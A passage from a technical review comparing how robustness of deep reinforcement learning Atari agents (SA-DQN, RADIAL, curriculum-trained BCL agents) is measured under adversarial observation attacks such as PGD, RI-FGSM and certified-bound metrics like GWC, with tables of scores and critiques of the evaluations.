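| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.25 | 0.998 |
| Pong | Standard DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.85 | −21 | 0.000 |
| | Standard A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.85 | −21 | 0.000 |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.75 | 21 | 1.000 |
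| | RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.894 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 0.755 |
| RoadRunner | Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |
| | Standard A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 | 0 | 0.000 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 | 0.602 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 | 0.994 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 | 31,885 | 0.923 |

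(A3C has no Freeway rows because it never learned the game.)

At 1/255, PGD-10 separates the standard DQN from the other agents but barely distinguishes those agents from one another. On BankHeist, the standard A3C agent even scores higher than RADIAL-A3C under this attack, 1,102.5 to 975. RADIAL-A3C scores higher under GWC, 851.5 to 0.5, and under PGD-10 at 3/255.

The original comparison also includes RS-DQN, Fischer and colleagues' method, which trains a second "student" network on attacked frames to choose the action that an ordinary Q-network prefers on the clean ones. Oikarinen and colleagues had no RS-DQN agents to attack, so they copied the published four-step scores, each an average over 15 games. On BankHeist, RS-DQN scored 190.67 under attack and RADIAL-DQN scored 1,349.5. Most of this gap must come from how well the underlying agents play, so changing the attack would not remove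 it. Even without an attack, Fischer and colleagues' ordinary DQN scored only 222 on BankHeist, against 1,325.5 for the standard DQN in the table.

### How to compute GWC

Computing GWC means playing the real game and, at each step, taking the least valuable action that the bounds can't rule out. This requires no perturbed frames or gradients.

```
GWC(agent, ε):
    total = 0
    until the episode ends:
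        compute Q(s, a), low(a) and high(a) for every action a
        floor    = the highest low(a) among all actions
        possible = every action a with high(a) ≥ floor
        k        = the action in possible with the lowest Q(s, k)
        play k and add the reward to total
    output total
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one frame of Pong the Q-value is 5.0 for up (interval 4.2 to 5.8), 4.6 for staying put (3.9 to 5.3) and 1.0 for down (0.5 to 1.6). Down's upper bound of 1.6 is below the highest lower bound, 4.2, so no permitted perturbation can make the agent move down. Staying put can reach 4.2 and has a lower Q-value than up, so GWC has the agent stay put and continues the game from there. For A3C, GWC uses action probabilities instead of Q-values and picks the least probable of the possible actions. This is a cruder guide to harm, since the probabilities show which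 action the agent prefers but not how much reward it would lose by taking another.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that interval bound propagation requires about two extra forward passes through the network, far less computation than the ten gradient evaluations of ten-step PGD.

The Absolute Worst-Case Reward (AWC) is the lowest total reward on any branch when every possible action is followed at each step, not only the one with the lowest Q-value. If the bounds leave two possible actions at each of 100 decisions, there are $2^{100}$ branches, or about $10^{30}$. Zhang and colleagues had considered the same exhaustive calculation and rejected it as impractical for typical games.

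The ACR is the share of frames on which the bounds leave only one possible action. It weights all frames equally, so it can be a poor guide to the return. RADIAL-A3C on Pong has an ACR of only 0.755 but a perfect GWC of 21, because the uncertain frames don't lose it any points. SA-DQN on RoadRunner has a slightly lower ACR, 0.602, but a GWC of 0. The ACR also doesn't measure how well the agent plays. On Freeway, SA-DQN has a perfect ACR and a return of 30, while RADIAL-DQN has an ACR of 0.998 and a return of about 33. RADIAL-DQN has the lower ACR but the higher GWC on Freeway. Oikarinen and colleagues say the same of Pong, but both agents have a GWC of 21 there.

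### Checking the greedy shortcut on Freeway

Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with AWC, the exhaustive value, on a problem small enough to compute both. They used Freeway, in which the agent guides a chicken across a road, and tested only whether it would score its first point within 80 frames. GWC checks whether one sequence of actions earns the point, while AWC counts a success only if every possible sequence does.

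The two agreed in every episode at budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, presumably in units of 1/255. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes. In the other three, GWC recorded a point that a different sequence of possible actions would have prevented.

The agreement between GWC and AWC is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the greedy shortcut. The outcome is a single yes or no early in the game, so the check can't show how much the two might differ over a full episode. They also agree automatically at any budget where the agent always scores the point under both, or never does. The check used only a RADIAL agent, whose bounds leave few possible actions at these budgets. Most importantly, GWC and AWC use the same bounds, so their agreement doesn't show whether a real perturbation could cause the actions those bounds count as possible.

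### A weak attack or loose bounds

That second question matters for the most striking rows in the table. At 1/255, SA-DQN on RoadRunner scores 44,300 under PGD-10 and 0 on GWC. In the same order, the standard A3C agent scores 1,102.5 and 0.5 on BankHeist, and 21 and −21 on Pong. PGD may have missed perturbations that would ruin these agents' scores, the bounds may be so loose that GWC counts actions no perturbation could cause, or both may be true of the same agent.

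A toy example shows how loose bounds arise. Let an observation have one adjustable value $x$ between −1 and 1, with

$$Q(\text{up})=5+x,\qquad Q(\text{down})=4+x.$$

The intervals are 4 to 6 for up and 3 to 5 for down. They overlap, so GWC has the agent move down. But up leads by exactly 1 for every value of $x$, so no attack can change the agent's choice. The intervals overlap only because the lower bound for up is computed at $x=-1$ and the upper bound for down at $x=1$. Interval bound propagation introduces this kind of error at every layer of a network, and the errors accumulate. Training against the bounds reduces the errors, while networks without such training tend to have very wide intervals.

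For the standard A3C agent, this makes GWC nearly uninformative. Its ACR is 0.000 in all three games, so the bounds leave at least two possible actions on practically every frame. GWC takes the lowest-ranked of these, so the agent almost never takes its top-ranked action. Any Pong agent would lose badly under that rule, whether or not a real attacker could force those actions. Zhang and colleagues' PGD-trained SA-DQN agent on Pong also had an ACR of 0, and would probably have got a GWC close to −21 for the same reason, however robust it was.

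Oikarinen and colleagues give two reasons why standard A3C does so well against PGD. One is that their A3C network uses max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch and so remove the effect of many small changes. If this is the explanation, the robustness is real and GWC is far too pessimistic. The other is that A3C's training is more random, so the agent copes better with the occasional random action that an untargeted attack causes. In that case, PGD does change some actions without hurting the agent's performance, and an attacker who chose the actions carefully might do much more damage.

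PGD-10 cuts A3C's return on BankHeist to 534.5 at 3/255 and 115 at 5/255, and on Pong the return collapses between 3/255 and 5/255. The attack therefore gets usable gradients from these agents, at least at the larger budgets. These results don't show that the agents are fragile at 1/255, because the larger budgets allow perturbations of more than 1/255.

SA-DQN on RoadRunner is a harder case because the bounds certify most of its actions. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps from ten to 50, their RoadRunner agent's return fell only from 44,732 to 44,678. This adds little evidence of robustness, because both attacks start at the true frame and, with the step size of ε/K that they call typical, run nearly the same search.

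A better experiment would take each frame where GWC departs from the agent's preferred action and run a targeted attack, with random starts, to make the agent take the action GWC chose. If this worked on most of those frames, the gap would be due to a weak PGD attack. If it kept failing, the evaluator could compute tighter bounds for the same frames to check whether the action is still possible. Computing an exact answer for every frame is infeasible, since Oikarinen and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard.

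### No guarantee in either direction

If the policy and the game are both deterministic, then for a given starting state

$$\text{AWC}\le \text{true worst case}\le \text{return under PGD},\qquad \text{AWC}\le\text{GWC}.$$

AWC is a guarantee because the bounds include every action an attacker could cause, and perhaps some others, but it covers only the starting states that were checked. GWC can be lower than the true worst case because the bounds are loose, or higher because the action with the lowest Q-value isn't always the most damaging.

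Q-values can mislead here because they assume good play from the next step on, which an agent under constant attack may not manage. Suppose the bounds leave three possible actions at a junction, with Q-values of 10 for straight on, 8 for right and 6 for left (again invented). Left is a detour that always ends safely. Right leads past a bomb, which the agent easily avoids unless its next frame is perturbed. GWC goes left and returns 6, but the strongest attacker would send the agent right and then into the bomb. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call attacks with this flaw "myopic" in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* and use a similar trap to show that blocking the best action at each step isn't always the strongest attack.

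Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, replace the ordinary Q-value with one that assumes the attack will continue:

$$W(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'\in A(s')}W(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $A(s')$ is the set of actions a perturbation can cause in the next state, and the minimum replaces the maximum in the equation for ordinary optimal play. In the junction example, $W$ for going right would include the bomb. Liang and colleagues prove that the solution is the exact worst-case value. If certified bounds give a larger set than $A(s')$, the solution is a lower bound on that value. In practice they train a neural network to approximate $W$, so the guarantee is lost again, this time because of the network's errors instead of GWC's greedy choices.

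### Does GWC favour agents trained on bounds?

RADIAL's training loss penalises overlap between the intervals of different actions, and GWC's list of possible actions contains exactly those whose intervals overlap the top one. An agent with a low RADIAL loss will therefore tend to have a short list and a good GWC, even if it resists real perturbations no better than another agent. A robust agent with loose bounds can still have a poor GWC, so GWC is a poor way to compare RADIAL with PGD-trained agents, or with any method that ignores bounds.

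The comparison with SA-DQN is fairer, because SA-DQN also trains on certified bounds, though tighter ones than RADIAL uses. If the evaluation used interval bound propagation throughout, SA-DQN's ACR might be lower because those bounds are looser than the ones it trained on. The reported ACRs give some reason to doubt that this effect is large. Oikarinen and colleagues report 0.602 for SA-DQN on RoadRunner, higher than the 0.475 Zhang and colleagues published, though the two figures may not come from the same trained agent.

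RADIAL-DQN also outscores SA-DQN on RoadRunner under PGD-10, which doesn't use bounds, at the larger budgets, by 39,560 to 20,170 at 3/255 and by 23,820 to 3,350 at 5/255. RADIAL-DQN's lead is therefore probably real, but the GWC gap of 45,770 to 0 at 1/255 may greatly exaggerate it. Oikarinen and colleagues report GWC only at 1/255, so PGD-10 is the only evidence on Atari for their claim that RADIAL agents can resist perturbations five times larger than earlier agents could. Wu and Vorobeychik later attacked RADIAL agents with 30 steps.

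### When an attack raises the score

In a few cells of the table, an attack appears to increase the agent's return. On Freeway, RADIAL-DQN's return rises from 33.2 without an attack to 33.35 at 1/255 and 33.4 at 3/255, and SA-DQN's rises from 30 to 30.05. Oikarinen and colleagues find this unsurprising because untargeted PGD only tries to change the agent's action. The agent's original behavior may not have been the best, so changing it can increase the return. They take this as a sign that untargeted PGD is a weak attack.

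The argument is sound, but Freeway is a poor example of it. The standard errors for RADIAL-DQN are 0.19 without an attack and 0.13 at 3/255, so a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance. At 1/255 the bounds guarantee 99.8% of its actions, so the attack can hardly raise or lower the score. Fischer and colleagues' results contain a larger rise that is probably noise too. One of their RS-DQN agents averaged 97 on BankHeist under one attack step, 121 under four and 160 under 50, but each average comes from 15 games, and the standard errors are roughly 40 to 50.

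Zhang and colleagues report clearer cases of an attack raising returns in simulated robots. An attack that uses the agent's own value estimates raised one Hopper agent's average return from 3,523 to 3,666, and one Walker2d agent's from 4,912 to 5,019. With 50 episodes per average, both rises are at least three standard errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that this attack works badly on PPO agents because it looks for the false observation with the lowest estimated value, but the action the agent takes in response may still be good in its true situation.

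An attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, since a perturbation of zero is within every budget. The worst-case return therefore can't exceed the return without an attack, so an evaluator who reports the lowest score across several attacks should include the unattacked score.

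## Four attacks on the same Atari agents: how 30 steps reordered the methods

Wu and Vorobeychik reported the lowest score across several attacks. They ran up to four attacks on each of 108 trained agents in the same four Atari games. They also published the individual scores, which show that the ranking would in many cases have been completely different with fewer attacks.

### How the curriculum works

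Curriculum learning means training on easy examples before hard ones. Here, a harder example is one with a larger perturbation budget. Wu and Vorobeychik call their version Bootstrapped Opportunistic Adversarial Curriculum Learning (BCL). It usually raises the budget by 1/255 at a time and does the following at each level:

1. Train the best agent so far against the current budget for 4.5 million frames. Repeat this up to K times from the same starting weights, where K is 5 for BankHeist and usually 3 elsewhere.
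2. Score each resulting agent by its return without an attack plus its average attacked return at the current and previous budgets.
3. Keep the agent with the highest score and move on.

A cautious variant, BCL-C, goes through every level. A faster one, BCL-MOS, jumps to the smallest budget that the agent can't yet handle.

The training perturbations come from RI-FGSM, with a loss meant to cause harmful actions and not just different ones. The attacker minimises

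$$\sum_a \tilde\pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,Q_{\text{target}}(s,a),$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the softmax of the agent's Q-values on the perturbed frame, and $Q_{\text{target}}$ is a second copy of the network that DQN training keeps for estimating values. The agent then trains on a mixture of its ordinary loss and

$$\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a')-Q(s+\delta,a)\big)^2+\sum_{y\neq a}\big(Q(s,y)-Q(s+\delta,y)\big)^2.$$

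The squared term on the left trains the agent to value the action it took correctly even when it sees the perturbed frame. The sum on the right keeps its values for the other actions close to those on the true frame. Wu and Vorobeychik label this kind of training "AT". They also ran the curriculum with RADIAL's penalty on certified bounds instead, which gives the following set of agents:

| Label | Starts from | Trains on | Training runs on Pong |
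|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DQN-ε | Standard DQN | RI-FGSM at a single budget ε | 1 |
| NCL-AT-DQN | Standard DQN | RI-FGSM, rising budget, one run per level | 25 |
| BCL-C-AT-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | RI-FGSM, rising budget, best of several runs | 66 |
| BCL-MOS-AT-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | The same, with levels skipped | 18 to 20 |
| NCL-RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Certified bounds, rising budget, one run per level | 4 to 10 |
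| BCL-RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | Certified bounds, rising budget, best of up to three runs | 8 to 29 |

The BankHeist and RoadRunner tests also include BCL-RADIAL+AT-DQN, which continues training a finished BCL-RADIAL agent with RI-FGSM. For comparison, Wu and Vorobeychik attacked the standard DQN and SA-DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues released and the RADIAL-DQN agents that Oikarinen and colleagues released.

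The test budgets are 10, 20 and 25/255 for Pong, 10, 15 and 20/255 for Freeway, and 5, 10 and 15/255 for BankHeist and RoadRunner. Every score is an average over 20 episodes. Wu and Vorobeychik repeated each training procedure three times, and their main table is meant to show the median run, ranked by the sum of its return without an attack and its average return under attack.

### Ten steps against thirty

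On Pong at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scores a perfect 21 under the ten-step PGD attack of Oikarinen and colleagues. Under 30-step PGD, Wu and Vorobeychik report that it scores −17.7, losing nearly every point. This figure appears only in their introduction, because their Pong tables start at 10/255. The two papers can be compared more fully on BankHeist and RoadRunner, where both tested the same budget.

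| Agents at 5/255 | No attack (2021 / 2022) | PGD-10 (2021) | PGD-30 (2022) | Lowest of four (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,237.6 / 1,237.5 | 1,130.0 | 1,155.5 | 1,126.0 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 / 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 761.0 | 581.5 |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 / 45,870 | 3,350 | 985 | 985 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 / 44,595 | 23,820 | 7,195 | 7,195 |

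On BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN leads the other method by about 50 points under PGD-10 but trails it by almost 400 under PGD-30. On RoadRunner the order stays the same, and both agents score about 70% lower under PGD-30 than under PGD-10.

The 20 extra steps may not be the only cause, because other things may have differed between the tests. The weights and screen preprocessing probably match, since Wu and Vorobeychik used the released agents and built on RADIAL's code. The scores without an attack are also nearly identical in the two papers, though this isn't proof, because they could have been copied from the earlier paper. Wu and Vorobeychik used version 2 of RADIAL-DQN, the better of the two released versions, as the benchmark.

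Wu and Vorobeychik give a step size of 0.1 without a unit. If it is on the 0-to-1 brightness scale, each of their 30 steps is about five times the whole budget of 5/255. If the ten-step attack used the common step size of ε/K, each of its steps was about 0.002, some 50 times smaller. If both are true, the size of the steps might matter more than their number.

SA-DQN scored slightly higher on BankHeist under PGD-30 than under PGD-10, so PGD-30 wasn't stronger against every agent. RADIAL-DQN's score on Pong fell far too much for sampling noise to explain, which shows that the agent is fragile at 5/255 whatever the cause. Running 10 and 30 steps at both step sizes on the released agents could identify the cause, and would take four short tests per game.

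### Rank reversals on RoadRunner

In Wu and Vorobeychik's tables, each attack has the same settings for every agent, so differences between papers can't explain a change in the methods' order. The table below shows RoadRunner at the smallest and largest budgets. "Run" followed by a number means one of the three repetitions of a training procedure.

| Agent | PGD-30 | RI-FGSM | Multi | Multi-T | Lowest |
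|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget 5/255** | | | | | |
| RADIAL-DQN | 7,195 | 24,425 | 21,115 | 22,345 | 7,195 |
| AT-DQN-15/255 (Run 2) | 15,640 | 22,430 | 23,655 | 24,195 | 15,640 |
| AT-DQN-5/255 (Run 3) | 375 | 29,520 | 25,665 | 27,275 | 375 |
| **Budget 15/255** | | | | | |
| AT-DQN-15/255 (Run 2) | 1,555 | 21,350 | 20,415 | 19,695 | 1,555 |
| AT-DQN-15/255 (Run 3) | 0 | 24,815 | 18,800 | 20,255 | 0 |
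| BCL-MOS-AT-DQN (Run 3) | 2,905 | 13,930 | 12,465 | 14,620 | 2,905 |
| BCL-C-AT-DQN (Run 2) | 6,335 | 40,395 | 35,080 | 33,810 | 6,335 |
| BCL-RADIAL-DQN (Run 1) | 41,045 | 12,120 | 7,970 | 6,350 | 6,350 |

At 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scores higher than AT-DQN-15/255 (Run 2) under RI-FGSM, 24,425 to 22,430, but less than half as much under PGD-30, 7,195 to 15,640. The lead under RI-FGSM is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it may well be noise, and the RI-FGSM results don't reliably separate the two agents. The gap under PGD-30 is clear, at nearly seven standard errors.

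The reversal is clearer for AT-DQN-5/255 (Run 3), which scores higher than RADIAL-DQN under all three random-start attacks. Under PGD-30 it scores only 375, about a twentieth of RADIAL-DQN's score.

The same thing happens at 15/255. AT-DQN-15/255 (Run 2) falls from 21,350 under RI-FGSM to 1,555 under PGD-30, a factor of almost 14. AT-DQN-15/255 (Run 3) scores 24,815 under RI-FGSM, far above the 13,930 of BCL-MOS-AT-DQN (Run 3). Under PGD-30, the AT-DQN agent scores 0 and the BCL-MOS agent scores 2,905.

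PGD-30 is not always the better attack, as the last two rows of the table show. These are the agents that represent their methods in the main results. BCL-RADIAL-DQN scores nearly 35,000 points higher than BCL-C-AT-DQN under PGD-30, but more than 27,000 points lower under Multi-T. Their lowest scores across the four attacks are nearly equal, at 6,350 and 6,335 respectively.

### How often each attack was the strongest

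Wu and Vorobeychik ran only PGD-30 on 19 of the 108 agents. It reduced all 19 to the lowest possible return at every budget, so no other attack could have lowered their returns further. The researchers ran all four attacks on the other 89 agents at three budgets, which gives 267 comparisons.

| Agents | Comparisons | PGD-30 alone lowest | PGD-30 tied for lowest | Another attack lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
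| Trained on RI-FGSM (AT) | 183 | 139 | 21 | 23 |
| Curriculum on certified bounds | 60 | 5 | 12 | 43 |
| Certified bounds, then RI-FGSM | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Released SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN | 18 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 267 | 159 | 34 | 74 |

PGD-30 was therefore the strongest attack, alone or tied, in 72% of comparisons. In the 74 cases where it wasn't, the sole strongest attack was Multi-T in 27, Multi in 22 and plain RI-FGSM in six. The other 19 were ties among the random-start attacks.

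An agent's training method predicts the strongest attack well. Other attacks rarely beat PGD-30 on agents trained on RI-FGSM, but they beat it in 43 of 60 comparisons on agents trained through the curriculum with certified bounds. This fits Wu and Vorobeychik's interpretation that Multi-T is often strongest when an agent's gradients are obfuscated, and PGD-30 typically is otherwise.

Many of these wins are tiny, such as 20.9 against 21.0 on Pong. A cruder test is whether an attack pushes an agent below half its normal return or, on Pong, from winning to losing. In 17 comparisons, at least one random-start attack did this and PGD-30 did not. Fifteen of these involve the curriculum on certified bounds. In 48 other comparisons, only PGD-30 did it. An evaluator who could keep only one of the four attacks should probably keep PGD-30, but would then badly overrate a whole class of agents.

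Even all four attacks together missed some harmful perturbations. A perturbation allowed at 15/255 is also allowed at 20/255, so an agent's worst case can't improve as the budget grows. On Freeway, the lowest scores of one NCL-RADIAL-DQN agent are 11.9, 0.2 and 13.0 as the budget rises, but its worst case at 20/255 must be about 0.2 or lower. The lowest scores of the NCL-RADIAL-DQN agent in the main results also rise with the budget, from 9.7 to 11.6 to 18.0. Carrying the lowest score forward from smaller budgets would fix this without another attack.

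### Training on the test attack

Three of the four attacks are versions of RI-FGSM, which also produced the training perturbations for every AT agent. Training and testing use the same step size, 0.375, and possibly the same loss, though the published definitions are unclear on this. A high score under RI-FGSM therefore mostly shows that these agents resist the kind of attack they were trained on.

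BankHeist has the most extreme cases. One AT-DQN-15/255 agent scores 771 under RI-FGSM at 15/255 and 1 under PGD-30. Another scores 228.5, 371.5 and 422.5 under RI-FGSM as the budget rises from 5/255 to 15/255, so the attack becomes less effective with a larger budget. The agent trained on perturbations of 15/255 and seems to have learned to handle roughly that size. Under PGD-30 it scores 12.5 at 5/255 and 0 at both larger budgets.

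More random starts strengthen the attack only a little. On RoadRunner at 15/255, AT-DQN-15/255 (Run 2) loses less than a tenth of its RI-FGSM score when the attacker gets 1,000 starts instead of one. The attacker still takes a single large step from each start, and the agent was trained against such steps. A 30-step attack with a different loss reaches perturbations that the agent probably never saw in training.

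Training on a single-step attack doesn't always fail in this way. Wu and Vorobeychik trained PPO agents on RI-FGSM in the Procgen game FruitBot and tested them only with PGD-30, over 1,000 episodes. At a budget of 10/255 on the training levels, an agent trained at one fixed budget scored 28.7, close to its normal score of 31.1, while the standard PPO agent scored 2.4. On Freeway, none of the nine AT-DQN agents scored above 0.1 under PGD-30 at the same budget. Whether robustness to one attack carries over to another seems to depend on the game and the algorithm, so it has to be measured each time.

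For the game Jumper, Wu and Vorobeychik trained agents on ten-step PGD and tested them only with 30-step PGD, so the training and test attacks overlap. Their best method scored 8.15 on the training levels at 10/255, against 3.42 for standard PPO. A random-start attack would have been a more independent check, because random starts often found weaknesses that PGD-30 missed on Atari.

A test attack can also affect the results if it is used to choose the agents. BCL keeps whichever training run does best under attack. On Procgen, it uses a PGD-30 score to determine when the curriculum can skip ahead, and PGD-30 is also the final test. For Atari, Wu and Vorobeychik mention only "adversarial attacks" at this stage. If these include the four attacks used in the final test, the curriculum selected agents that do well on that test. Testing the agents with an attack that wasn't used to select them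 would show how much this matters.

### The spread between training runs

The standard errors in these tables measure how much one agent's return varies between episodes. They don't include the variation between training runs, which is often far larger. The table gives the lowest score under attack for each of three repetitions.

| Training procedure | Test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
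| BCL-RADIAL-DQN | Pong, 10/255 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| AT-DQN-25/255 | Pong, 10/255 | 9.9 | −16.9 | 18.0 |
| NCL-AT-DQN | Freeway, 10/255 | 22.0 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| NCL-RADIAL-DQN | BankHeist, 10/255 | 1,243.0 | 59.5 | 198.5 |
| AT-DQN-5/255 | RoadRunner, 5/255 | 13,150 | 20,160 | 375 |
| BCL-C-AT-DQN | RoadRunner, 5/255 | 33,535 | 31,305 | 35,535 |

The three BCL-RADIAL runs on Pong each have a standard error of 0.0, but one loses every point and the other two win every point, so an error bar from one agent can't support a claim about the method used to train that agent.

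The choice of run also affects the published comparison. In the first version of the paper, the AT-DQN row for Pong gives the scores of the best of the three AT-DQN-25/255 agents, which are 18.0, −0.8 and −19.4 at the three budgets. A later version gives the middle agent's scores instead, which are 9.9, −20.8 and −21.0. The correction lowers the baseline by 20 points at 20/255, but it doesn't change the paper's conclusions, because the BCL-C-AT and BCL-MOS-AT agents score about 21 at all three budgets.

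Variation between agents trained with the same method also makes the rank reversals on RoadRunner much weaker evidence about training methods than about individual agents. The reversals are solid for the individual agents, since each agent's weights are the same under every attack. But of the three AT-DQN-15/255 agents, two beat RADIAL-DQN under PGD-30 at 5/255 and the third loses to it. RADIAL-DQN and SA-DQN each have only one released agent per game in this comparison, so these tables don't show how much their scores would vary with retraining.

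### What the claims of improvement rest on

Wu and Vorobeychik claim large gains in robustness, especially at the largest budgets. The lowest scores in their main table support this in three of the four games.

| Agent | Pong, 25/255 | Freeway, 20/255 | BankHeist, 15/255 | RoadRunner, 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | −21.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0 |
| BCL-C-AT-DQN | 21.0 | 17.4 | 250.5 | 6,335 |
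| BCL-MOS-AT-DQN | 20.9 | 20.8 | 586.5 | 1,195 |
| BCL-RADIAL-DQN | −21.0 | 21.2 | 228.5 | 6,350 |
| BCL-RADIAL+AT-DQN | – | – | 961.5 | 25,325 |

The evidence for robustness is strongest on Pong, where all six BCL-C-AT and BCL-MOS-AT agents score at least 20 under all four attacks at every budget. The result therefore holds across attacks and training runs. PGD-30 was also effective against most of the other AT agents on Pong, which makes it less likely that it stalled against these six. This evidence is about as convincing as four gradient attacks can provide, but the scores are still only upper limits on how well the agents would do in the worst case.

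The size of the improvement on Pong is harder to judge. According to the paper's abstract, the best earlier method could tolerate only 5/255. This refers to RADIAL-A3C, which scored 21 at that budget when Oikarinen and colleagues tested it, but they tried no larger budget. Wu and Vorobeychik's tables don't include RADIAL-A3C, so its actual limit could be higher than 5/255, or lower under a stronger attack.

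On RoadRunner, the headline agent, BCL-RADIAL+AT-DQN, has exactly the same return, 42,490, without an attack and under PGD-30 at all three budgets, which usually means the attack has stalled. Its lowest score, 25,325, therefore comes entirely from the random-start attacks, and the final stage of its training used one of them, RI-FGSM. The agent may be more robust than the rest, but that score is the least trustworthy number in the table. The same method's result on BankHeist is better supported, because PGD-30 lowers that agent's return to 961.5.

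On Freeway, the advantage over SA-DQN at 20/255 is about one point, and BCL-C-AT-DQN scores lower than SA-DQN. Oddly, under RI-FGSM at 20/255, SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and four of the six agents from the curriculum on certified bounds all score between 21.7 and 21.9. The attack may lock these agents into a fixed behaviour, such as always walking up the road, which earns about that much whatever is on the screen. If so, a score around 21 would reflect how the game awards points more than the agent's robustness. Running an agent that always moves up would settle this. Wu and Vorobeychik left out the Procgen game CoinRun for a similar reason, after finding that always taking one action does as well as RADIAL-PPO regardless of the budget.

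Wu and Vorobeychik attribute the BCL agents' better results to the curriculum, particularly to keeping the best of several runs. They describe the computational constraints as equal for all methods, but the limits are equal only for each training run. On Pong, BCL-C-AT-DQN used 66 runs of about 12 hours each, or 33 days on one graphics card, while AT-DQN used a single run.

More training can't be the only explanation, because NCL-AT-DQN had 25 runs on Pong and still scored −21 at 20/255 all three times. But NCL-AT-DQN began from a standard DQN, while the BCL-AT agents began from RADIAL-DQN, which already resisted small perturbations. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of choosing the best run with the effect of a better starting point. NCL-RADIAL-DQN and BCL-RADIAL-DQN share a starting point. On Pong at 10/255, one of three NCL agents and two of three BCL agents withstand the attack,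 which is hardly a difference. On RoadRunner, Wu and Vorobeychik use two of the same agents for both methods, because those two needed only one run per level.

The released baselines were also trained for much smaller perturbations than Wu and Vorobeychik tested. RADIAL-DQN was trained with a budget of 1/255, and Wu and Vorobeychik treat it as robust up to 3/255, but their tests start at 5 or 10/255. The low scores show that RADIAL-DQN's robustness doesn't extend to those budgets. They don't contradict what Oikarinen and colleagues found at 1/255.

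### Other tests of the RADIAL agents

Using 30 steps is not enough on its own to defeat this kind of training. A year before the curriculum study, Sun and colleagues attacked SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and RADIAL-A3C agents on RoadRunner and BankHeist, computing every perturbation with 30-step PGD. They found the robust agents much harder to attack than standard ones, as the original papers had claimed.

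Liang and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in 2022, finding that SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN held up against PGD but not against PA-AD. In PA-AD, an attack by Sun and colleagues, a trained network decides how to push the agent's behaviour, and PGD then finds the perturbation. Liang and colleagues report that their method, WocaR-DQN, earned 539% more reward than RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner.

Some of that gap may come from the weights they tested. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) tested the released RADIAL-DQN agents on two Atari games and got better scores than Liang and colleagues had. It gives the released weights as a possible reason. In these tests, RADIAL-DQN did well at small budgets and failed at large ones, which agrees with the curriculum study.

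## Atari agents on which one step beat ten, and the choice of loss

In most of Wu and Vorobeychik's comparisons, the 30-step attack did more damage than the one-step attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) reports the opposite for an agent trained on the Atari game Qbert with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The agent's average return was 168 under FGSM and 437 under ten-step PGD. Both attacks had the same budget and objective.

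Qiaoben and colleagues obtained this result by testing each of four objectives with both FGSM and PGD-10. Testing every combination helps to separate the effect of what the attacker tries to achieve on each frame from the effect of how thoroughly it searches for a perturbation that achieves it.

### Four objectives for one attacker

Two of the objectives, called MAD for maximal action difference, are designed to change the victim's behaviour as much as possible. Deterministic MAD uses the cross-entropy loss, as Huang and colleagues did. Stochastic MAD, from Zhang and colleagues, maximises the KL divergence between all the action probabilities on the true frame and those on the perturbed frame. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero only when they are identical.

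The critic objective aims for harm instead of change. As Qiaoben and colleagues describe it, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

the reward the victim can expect after choosing its action from the perturbed frame. As in GWC, the Q-values assume normal play from the next step on. (A2C's critic usually rates whole states, not individual actions, and the paper doesn't explain how the objective works there.)

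Their own method, the two-stage attack, drops that assumption. The attacker first trains a separate agent to play the game as badly as possible by flipping the sign of the reward. This gives a harmful policy $\pi^-$. During the test, the attacker perturbs each frame to bring the victim's action probabilities as close as possible to those of the harmful policy:

$$\min_{\delta}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s+\delta)\,\|\,\pi^-(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

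In a small grid world in the paper, much like Sun and colleagues' trap, this can beat an untargeted attack. The best routes to a +1 square and a −1 square require the same move at the same junction, so an attack that always changes the agent's preferred move also turns it away from the penalty.

Training the harmful policy took one million game steps, compared with 40 million for the A2C victim. Qiaoben and colleagues trained five harmful policies for each test and used the one with the median result. This training doesn't involve the victim, so one harmful policy could be used against many victims that play the same game. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against a particular victim, as in much of the work on robot control, don't have this advantage.

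### The results on A2C

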